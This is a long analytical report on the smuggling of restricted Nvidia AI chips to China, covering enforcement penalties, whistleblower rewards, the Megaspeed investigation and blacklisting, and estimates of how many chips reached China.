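The gain falls to zero when the chance of being caught, p, equals 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + k). With a fine of twice the value, p is 0.3 ÷ 2.3, or about 13 per cent. With a fine of four times the value, p is 0.3 ÷ 4.3, or about 7 per cent. A seller that cares only about its average profit would therefore smuggle if it thought its chance of being caught was below the level for the fine it faced.

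The result depends heavily on the profit margin:

| Profit as a share of the sale | Detection needed with a fine of twice the value | Detection needed with a fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 13% | 7% |
| 60% | 23% | 13% |

The 30 per cent is only an illustration. H200 server prices rose in mainland China, so someone who bought at the normal price could have made much more.

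At a 30 per cent margin, doubling the fine changes the decision to smuggle only if the chance of detection is between 7 and 13 per cent. Below that range, smuggling is profitable under either fine, and above it, the present fine is already enough to make smuggling unprofitable. The real chance is unknown because nobody knows how many shipments go undetected.

The calculation also assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum fine and that the seller can pay it. A small company whose assets are worth only a tenth of the shipment can lose no more than those assets, however large the fine, so smuggling is profitable for it unless the chance of detection exceeds 75 per cent. Raising the maximum would therefore mainly deter established companies and have little effect on the shell companies that smugglers often use.

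Other assumptions make smuggling look more attractive than it is. If agents seize the goods before the buyer pays, the seller also loses what it spent on them, and the two thresholds fall to 10 and 6 per cent. A seller that makes ten deals, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught on each, has about a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and investigators may then uncover the other nine.

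The calculation also leaves out prison and damage to a business. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the charges. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, a Russian trade report, gives a fall of over a quarter and puts the loss at $6 billion, more than the $5 billion BIS could demand if the whole $2.5 billion had been unlawful sales. Shareholders bore most of this loss, however, and the people who arrange a sale may still gain if they earn a bonus and escape prosecution.

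Higher fines could also discourage companies from reporting their own violations, a risk that Peters acknowledged. A company that discovers an old unlawful sale can report it or hope that nobody notices. If the maximum fine doubles, the company will need a larger reduction in its fine to be persuaded to report the sale.

BIS has already begun to impose larger penalties. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that its total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He claimed that many companies had previously treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". In February 2026 BIS settled with Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, for $252 million, the legal maximum. But many of the middlemen who trade in smuggled chips could not pay such a fine.

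More staff would raise the chance of detection. Kessler said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked Congress to increase the unit from 299 positions to 669, including more inspectors overseas. The cost looks modest compared with what enforcement brings in. Peters said his unit received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and generated about $278 million in penalties, confiscated property and restitution. By the deterrence calculation above, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 15 per cent would deter a seller that a fourfold fine alone would not.

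### Exporters' own checks

Manufacturers and distributors see orders long before the government does, so they have the best chance of stopping a diversion early. They also have a financial reason not to look too closely. About 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

Super Micro sent auditors, but the alleged scheme shows two weaknesses in such checks. First, Liaw, a senior executive who wanted the sales to go ahead, allegedly helped deceive the compliance staff. A company can reduce this risk by having its auditors report to directors who have no part in sales, though Liaw himself sat on the board. Second, auditors can mistake a dummy with the right serial number for a working server. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies, and lawmakers have proposed chips that report their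 location.

Jacobs notes that Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in 2024 over concerns about the company's controls. The resignation gives investors and regulators reason to doubt the company's description of its compliance programme as "robust", but it does not show that anyone outside the alleged scheme knew about the smuggling.

The broad legal meaning of "knowledge" also gives companies some reason to check. But a seller who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may lack that knowledge, even if the goods end up in China.

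### Rewards for whistleblowers

Smuggling on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case needs many people, including brokers, warehouse workers and logistics staff, any of whom could inform the authorities. A bill called the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay them to do so. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, and CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that a House committee had approved its own version in April.

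Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Foreigners could qualify, and informants could report anonymously, though BIS might require their names before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employer that punished an informant might have to reinstate them with double back pay.

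For the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion and a whistleblower's reward would be between $100 million and $300 million. A warehouse worker would have a strong reason to report the scheme, and its organisers would have to worry that any employee might do so. This would strengthen deterrence by raising the probability of detection, without requiring BIS to watch every warehouse.

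The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, credits that programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. It also cites a case in which Singapore's authorities arrested three people in March 2025 over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip. The tip shows that some insiders will come forward without a reward, but not how many more would do so for money.

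The Treasury already pays for some information about sanctions and money laundering, and BIS has encouraged people to use that scheme. But an informant can get a reward only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, not if BIS alone fines the exporter.

Companies worry that rewards would encourage staff to exaggerate, or to go to the government before telling their employer. To limit this, the bill requires informants to swear to their claims before receiving an award, and lets BIS bar people who repeatedly file baseless reports. It also generally excludes compliance staff unless they have reported the problem internally and waited 120 days. They can go to BIS sooner if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation or significant financial harm is likely. The waiting period protects internal reporting, but it is long compared with the few weeks in which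 $510 million of servers allegedly left for China.

BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, so more tips might just add to the backlog. IAPS replies that an insider can supply better evidence than BIS usually has, and that the bill would let BIS spend some of the fines on investigations. This reply is persuasive if tips come with documents or photographs, because investigators could then drop weaker leads.

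A harder problem is that the reward depends on BIS collecting a fine. IAPS concedes that many chip smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, with few assets and no presence in the United States. An employee who exposed one of them might take a serious personal risk and receive nothing. An employee who exposed a case like Gong's could also receive nothing, because the reward is a share only of fines imposed under ECRA, and prosecutors charged Gong only with conspiring to smuggle.

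## Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation

The sellers in those two prosecutions allegedly lied about where their chips were going. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case for investigators because it could openly buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese companies. It would generally have broken the export rules only if the chips themselves went to China. US officials have suspected since 2024 that some did. They have not charged anyone, and there is no public finding that Megaspeed broke the rules, according to *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), a Reuters story published by NDTV.

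### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia. That figure is Bloomberg's, as reported in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, it would equal about 15,000 servers, or 120,000 chips. It is nine times the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 in the Super Micro case, but it covers everything Megaspeed bought, wherever the goods ended up.

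Most of these purchases probably needed no licence, because BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to its licence list only in November 2026 and until then generally allowed cloud companies to rent chips to Chinese customers. But since October 2023 BIS has treated a company with a Chinese ultimate parent as Chinese, so if 7Road still owned Megaspeed after that date, Megaspeed's chips needed a licence even if they never left Singapore. Megaspeed's parent is now Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Outlook India describes Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, as its controlling shareholder.

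Much of the money may have come from Alibaba. An unnamed source told Reuters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia, and took some of their assets as security (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*). The source added that such prepayments are common in the industry. A lawful rental deal produces the same bank transfers as smuggling, so investigators have to find the servers to tell them apart.

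### How the inquiry went

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises a chronology of the case that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

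Megaspeed may have kept receiving Nvidia hardware after Nvidia banned it, because Nvidia supplies many customers through server makers. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. Some of it came from Giga Computing, part of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. If the shipments did continue into 2026, other companies were supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have restricted those companies as well as Nvidia.

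Nvidia's conduct before the ban is also in question. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice), told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia therefore waited at least five months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but it is a clear reason to scrutinise a customer more closely.

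In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This standard is narrower than the law's, because "knowledge" under the export rules includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. Nvidia could therefore have broken the rules without believing that Megaspeed was a smuggler, if a licence requirement applied and Nvidia ignored strong warning signs.

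There is also a dispute about Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the report and quotes Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Lawyers for a company that has to hand over records normally talk to investigators, so the contact alone is not suspicious, but Kessler's role would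 be more unusual if the report is right.

### What an end-use check can establish

The BIS visit in June 2025 was an end-use check, in which officials confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. If inspectors have a list of serial numbers, they can establish that particular servers were in the building that day.

Inspecting a random sample of servers can detect large-scale diversion without a check of every server, but it will often miss smaller losses. If a tenth of 15,000 servers had gone missing, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of the missing servers 96 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent had gone (150 servers, with 1,200 chips), the same sample would reveal a gap only 26 per cent of the time.

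Sampling works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can reach every site. Megaspeed's group had companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so inspectors visiting Singapore could not verify servers in Malaysia. A company warned of an inspection could also move machines from one site to the next before the inspectors arrived.

Even with an accurate count, inspectors can't tell where the servers will be next month or who is using them over a network. To identify the users, they would need the company's customer accounts and usage records.

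When a customer obstructs a check, BIS can act without finding the missing goods. According to the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), BIS blacklisted a company it accused of diverting goods to Russia partly because the company's evasive behaviour had prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

American agents depend on local authorities for much of this work. Singapore's police joined the visit to Megaspeed, but Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police have instead investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases. According to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, they found too little evidence to accuse Alice Huang of that offence but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at the company. They are still investigating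 Megaspeed and six other people.

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told the February 2026 enforcement hearing that BIS had only 11 export control officers doing these checks overseas, Mangalorean reports. If each made two visits a week, they would manage about 1,100 a year across all controlled goods, not only AI chips. BIS's funding was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, or 4 per cent of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's group imported. Peters told the hearing that new money would pay for more officers abroad, and the larger staff that Kessler requested would include some.

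### The evidence of diversion

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and had received no evidence that it broke Malaysian law. This only weakly supports Megaspeed, because a shipment can break American export rules without breaking Malaysian law. The BIS visit evidently did not clear the company, since the Justice Department has kept its case open for more than a year since then.

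The most damaging public claim about Megaspeed comes from Indonesia, where police searched the premises of its local subsidiary early in 2026 at the FBI's request. A senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no Nvidia processors (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official said that most of the hardware Megaspeed's companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went on to China, possibly by private jet.

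The subsidiary had imported H100s, so the missing processors need an explanation, but they could have been at another site in Indonesia or in another country where Megaspeed operates. The rest of the account depends on one anonymous official, and the private jet is hard to believe as the main route. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving 1,000 servers would take around 50 flights at 20 servers per flight. Smugglers could carry more per flight if they removed the circuit boards first, but moving thousands of servers this way would still be conspicuous.

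### Why the blacklisting took 17 months

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving that it broke the law. According to a Federal Register notice, officials need articulable facts indicating that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The suspicions about Megaspeed in June 2025 might well have met that standard, but BIS did not list the company until 23 November 2026. By contrast, BIS listed Sophgo, the designer whose TSMC dies ended up in Huawei's chips, about three months after TechInsights' discovery.

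On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the failure to list Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). The committee that controls the list can add a name by majority vote, so State, Defense and the Treasury could together outvote Commerce and Energy. (The Trade Representative has no seat.) But Commerce chairs the committee, and a Commerce bureau publishes the list. Bessent's remark suggests that this let Commerce delay a listing in practice.

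According to an Axios account relayed by IBTimes UK, White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the autumn of 2025 to act, but he delayed because a listing could escalate trade tensions with China. The account also says Kessler told officials that the decision was Lutnick's. Commerce denies one part of the account, that Bessent and Lutnick had a confrontation at the White House.

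The wider record fits the Axios account. BIS added no companies to the Entity List in the 13 months between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, and during that time it suspended the Affiliates Rule after talks with Beijing. Reuters reported in June 2026 that, to avoid raising tensions, the administration had decided against listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. BIS did continue to remove names from the list. In November 2025 it took off one Chinese company and six aliases of another after promises of better compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*.

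There is a case for this restraint, because a listing might have achieved little after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and China could have responded with new limits on rare earths. But Megaspeed is in Singapore, and if Washington will not list a company there for fear of Beijing's reaction, Beijing has some influence over American enforcement well outside China. Other intermediaries can see that. Officials might also have wanted to avoid alerting suspects in a criminal case, but this doesn't explain much of the delay, because agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025 and the New York Times reported the investigation that October.

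Political pressure probably ended the delay. In the autumn of 2026 news organisations reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of passing information to Beijing. China calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November amid the controversy, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS listed Megaspeed. By then, members of both parties had attacked Commerce over the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. The Senate Banking Committee has since authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

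### What the blacklisting changes

Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything that falls under the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one. Shipments already on their way got 30 days' grace, according to The Free Press Journal. The listing does not remove chips Megaspeed already has, but it will make spare parts and software updates for them harder to get.

BIS's trade ban on Megaspeed omits a footnote that the agency has used for some other companies to cover a wider range of foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out the omission, and BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Both may be right, because the rules on advanced chips already apply worldwide. The missing footnote therefore probably matters only for weaker chips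 and other foreign-made equipment.

BIS listed six other companies at the same time: Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand) and PT Megaspeed International. It listed none of them under Indonesia, where police looked for the missing processors. BIS put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but it may have meant to cover the Indonesian subsidiary, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. MSFusion had denied any equity links with Megaspeed International, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

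Apex is the most contentious of the six because it belongs to Alibaba and its known role was as a customer that paid in advance. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but described no violation by Apex. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will seek "all legal avenues" to protect its rights.

The security for those payments may have worried BIS. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex, according to corporate records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. If the pledge covers AI servers and Speedmatrix defaults, Apex could claim them as a creditor. At the time of the pledge, Alibaba could generally rent the chips in such servers abroad but needed a licence to own them, so the pledge may have given it a claim to hardware it could not freely buy.

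## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

The effect of smuggling on Chinese AI depends on the total number of chips smuggled into China, which no customs office records. Researchers therefore have to estimate the total from indirect evidence. A smuggled chip may leave such evidence when it drops out of the legal supply chain and again when someone sells it in China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why better data are scarce. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers have used weapons that Ukrainian soldiers recovered to trace chips smuggled to Russia, but nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence about AI servers.

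### Seizures and prosecutions

Counting only documented cases is the safest method, but it gives very low numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Their combined value is about 3 per cent of the value of the goods that allegedly left for China in a few weeks in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

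Seizures give a minimum for how much smugglers tried to move. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts all the seizures linked to the same group at more than $25 million. These servers never reached a buyer, so they don't add to the number of chips in China.

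Prosecutions can come years after the shipments. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, for allegedly helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*). A count of the known 2024 cases made a year earlier would not have included these servers.

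Court papers can also overstate how many chips reached China. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging exports of 130 Nvidia servers, of which 74 reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. A total based on prosecutions is a minimum only if the allegations are true and the goods arrived.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. Its median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch sees a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

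Epoch made two separate estimates and combined them. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch listed allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and arrived at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly 90 per cent of the total.

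The Super Micro and Megaspeed figures are both uncertain. Prosecutors valued the servers that went to China in the Super Micro case at $510 million, but Epoch assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, because the indictment also alleges that most of the buyer's servers ended up there. For Megaspeed, Epoch starts from press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips and that Nvidia could find only about 86,000. It assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China. It then subtracts roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reports and scales the result up for undetected smuggling.

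The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Journalists found more than 70 distributors in one investigation in 2024 and nearly 100 in another. Epoch assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, and that each generally sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips in 2024, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without using a reseller.

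For each estimate, a computer repeatedly picks random values from the range of every input and calculates the total. This gives a spread of totals:

| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

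The two medians are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring. But the combined range is narrower than either estimate's own range because Epoch averaged the two sets of results. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent, and these are partly shared, since five cases appear in both lists and both estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

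Epoch also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. This is too strong, because the diversion estimate in its own model could be as low as 180,000 if enough of the allegations are wrong.

The claim that smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power also depends on an estimate of how much China imported legally or made itself. Epoch estimates that the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its count of alleged smuggling equal about a quarter of that amount, which implies roughly 1.2 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents makes the smuggled share 35 per cent. The share would be about 20 per cent at the low end of the interval for smuggled chips and 57 per cent at the high end.

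### What one assumption does to the total

The assumption that matters most in the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that has come to light. A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of Epoch's ranges for the two large cases:

1. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. The total is about 191,000.
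2. Taking off 20 per cent for inaccurate reports leaves about 153,000.
3. Dividing by the share detected gives the total smuggled.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the highest total is eight times the lowest. Excluding Megaspeed would change the total much less, from 610,000 to about 430,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent.

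Epoch's median is 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where studies suggest that the authorities detect 25 and 33 per cent. It argues that detection should be more common for chips than for some other illegal goods, since one arrest can expose a smuggler's earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy and nobody has measured the rate for chips. (Epoch is not even consistent about its range, which runs up to 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note.)

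### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In an October 2023 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year (CNAS (2023)). By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases and checked the result against online advertisements. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among sellers who stated how many chips they had, the average was about 1,200 in server listings and 400 in listings for individual cards. Taken at face value, this implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. But sellers inflate the count when they advertise chips they don't have or the same chips as other sellers. The count also leaves out chips bought privately through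 a broker. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Prices are evidence of a large trade. Press reports suggested that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If smugglers had been bringing in only small numbers, Chinese buyers would probably have bid the price up. Epoch is less sure about prices and allows for a mark-up of 50 to 100 per cent.

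Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk later projected the CNAS figure forward to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents in the same way as Epoch, so their results are easy to compare. Epoch gives these figures for all three:

| Estimate | Year | Chips, median (90 per cent interval) | H100-equivalents, median (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
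| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

According to Epoch's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, but their total computing power tripled because roughly half were Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

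The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

### Figures in the press

News reports give larger and smaller numbers, often for different things. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, though they may never have obtained all of them. The Financial Times put smuggling at over $1 billion in the three months from April 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20. That figure is based on Chinese resale prices, so a higher mark-up would mean fewer chips. Epoch converts it to about 24,000 chips.

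The Information has since alleged that one network moved about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If this is true, one network moved about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips for the whole country, and Epoch's estimate is probably too low. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that some of these chips may be the ones Megaspeed bought, so adding the figures together could count them twice.

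The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. The firm has not published the mix of chips or its method for converting between chips and power. Tom's Hardware divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of each chip and gets about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. These counts are probably too high if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, which also need power for other processors, networking and fans. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H200 server at about 10 kilowatts, which would reduce the H200 count to about 1.2 million. That would still be well above Epoch's median, though the SemiAnalysis estimate also runs to a later date.

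Figures can also change as outlets repeat them. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch estimated about two million chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the median in Epoch's own report and nearly double the top of its range.

### What trade statistics can show

Unlike court cases, customs data cover shipments nobody has investigated. The most useful method compares two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips.

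Smuggling would explain the gap well, because the exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs, while the importer breaks no Chinese law by buying the chips and has less reason to lie. But customs offices may also record the same goods differently, for example if one goes by where a server was made and the other by where the ship was going next. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's main estimate, claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling.

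A rise in imports is much weaker evidence. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024 (TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025)). At the same assumed price, China got about 30,000 chips if smugglers diverted a tenth of the combined $11.3 billion, and about 90,000 if they diverted three-tenths. We can't tell from the import figures what share was diverted, because Malaysia was also building large data centres and companies had reason to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

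Chips can also be smuggled after a lawful import. In 2026 a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre. The rack's maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a legal delivery to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The delivery would have appeared in trade statistics as ordinary Malaysian demand.

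The difference between what Nvidia bills to Singapore and what arrives there is a poor measure of smuggling, because many multinational companies pay for equipment through a Singapore office and have it delivered elsewhere. For example, an American company's Singapore office might pay $1 billion for servers that go straight from Taiwan to Texas. If Nvidia's accounts assign the sale to the billing address, they show $1 billion of revenue from Singapore, but the servers never pass through Singapore's customs. This adds $1 billion to the difference even though no chips were smuggled.

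Customs records also depend on what shippers declare. The servers seized in Kuala Lumpur in October 2026 were shipped as electrical components, so a search of the data for servers would have missed them. Some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data had suspiciously round prices and no recorded weight or freight cost (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

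### Smuggled chips and rented chips

None of these totals should include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves them out because renting was generally legal in the period its estimate covers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

It is often hard to tell which of the two a Chinese developer used. The researcher Will DePue analysed the published weights of several Chinese models and found signs that they had been trained on Blackwell chips, Fernholz reports. Such signs point to the type of chip but not its location. There is evidence that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, used both routes. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*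 (2026). Chinese financing documents suggest that it also rents banned servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

One check is whether the buyer's country has enough data-centre capacity to run the chips. The buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON. Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. One little-known company is unlikely to have been running them all there for foreign customers.

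### Nvidia's position and what officials concede

Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. Nvidia has also contested the largest disputed item in Epoch's list, Megaspeed's chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Huang said it had "counted every one". If so, fewer chips were smuggled than Epoch estimated. But Nvidia has not published how many chips it found at the additional sites, and two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

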